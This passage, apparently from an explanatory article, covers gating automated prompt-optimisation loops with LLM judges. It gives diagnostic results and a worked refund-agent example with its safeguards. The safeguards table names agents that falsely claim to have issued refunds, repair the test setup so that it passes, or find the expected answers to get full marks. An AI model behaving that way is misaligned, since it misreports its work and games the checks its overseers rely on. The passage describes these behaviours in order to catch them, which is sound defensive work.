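The diagnostic has three parts:

- Run the loop with a trusted verifier in control, and record the judge's scores without using them.
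- Compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question, as in Landesberg's within-prompt tests.
- Have the judge solve the tasks itself, counting unfinished answers as wrong. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet's accuracy was 84.0% when the researchers ignored unfinished answers and 62.6% when they counted them.

Sonnet solved 26.7% of the research mathematics problems with five options, with an AUC of 0.489. It answered 56.7% of the factual questions correctly, with an AUC of 0.735 (0.855 when the comparison mixed answers to different questions). Four judges from other companies also did poorly on the mathematics and much better on the factual questions.

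The researchers then let different gates control a loop that edits a skill. They ran three repeats on factual questions and two on mathematics.

| Task and gate | Final score | Harmful changes accepted | Good changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, verifier | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual, judge that passed the test | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual, judge that failed | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual, random choice | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
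| Mathematics, verifier | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics, judge that failed | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics, random choice | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed accepted no harmful changes, but its loop finished with a lower average score than the loop with the random gate. The test may therefore help rule out bad judges, but it doesn't identify judges that will improve a loop. Even the error rates are only suggestive because there were so few repeats.

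The model applies only to questions with one correct answer. Checking can be easier than solving when the judge has a rubric or outside evidence, such as a receipt that shows whether a customer paid. The diagnostic requires known answers for a sample of tasks, so a developer can't use it for tasks where nobody knows what a good result is.

### One loop with these safeguards

Imagine a shop that wants a better prompt for an agent that handles refunds and order changes. In each round, a model writes four new prompts, and the agent uses each one in 50 simulated conversations. The shop could arrange the rest of the round like this:

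- Code checks that each prompt keeps the required format and contains no copied test answers.
- The agent works in an isolated copy of the shop's systems, without access to the tests or the judge.
- Code compares the final order database with the expected one.
- A separate judge checks a short list of remaining requirements, such as whether the agent explained a refusal. It then compares each conversation with the current prompt's version, in both orders.
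- If the judge is unsure, a person decides.
- People also label a random sample of the latest conversations and keep a hidden set for auditing.

| Error | Safeguard that catches it |
|---|---|
| The judge believes a false claim that the agent issued a refund | The database check |
| The judge's reply is unreadable and the program invents a score | A rule that unreadable replies count as failures |
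| The agent repairs the test setup and the judge passes the result | Isolation, and a grader that counts only the first attempt |
| The agent finds the expected answers and the judge gives full marks | Isolation prevents this, and a canary case can reveal it |
| The judge doesn't understand the refund rules | A test in which it must decide sample refund cases itself |
| The judge guesses between two similar replies | Abstention, if its confidence is well calibrated |
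| The judge favours long apologies | Human labels on recent conversations |
| A new version of the judge scores differently | Anchor sets |

Human time is likely to limit how much of this the shop can do. Four prompts with 50 conversations each give 200 comparisons per round. If the judges decided 55.7% of them, as they did for summaries at the 90% target, people would have to decide the remaining 89 or so. The shop could avoid this work by counting undecided comparisons as ties and keeping the current prompt unless a new one clearly wins. This would slow improvement, but the shop would adopt fewer bad prompts.

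None of these safeguards catches an error in the standard they all use. Suppose the real policy allows returns for 30 days, but an import error changes it to 14 in every copy the loop uses. The expected database then shows no refund for a customer who returns an item after 20 days. The judge and the people who label conversations also read the 14-day policy. A prompt that wrongly refuses the customer would therefore pass every check, while one that follows the real policy would fail. Wahi's optimiser deleted correct tax rules for the same reason.

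The checks would also miss any effect that the requirements don't cover. A polite but discouraging prompt might lead customers to stop reporting problems, and every recorded conversation could still look satisfactory. To find either fault, the shop would need information from outside the loop, such as the original policy document or a survey of customers who never wrote back.
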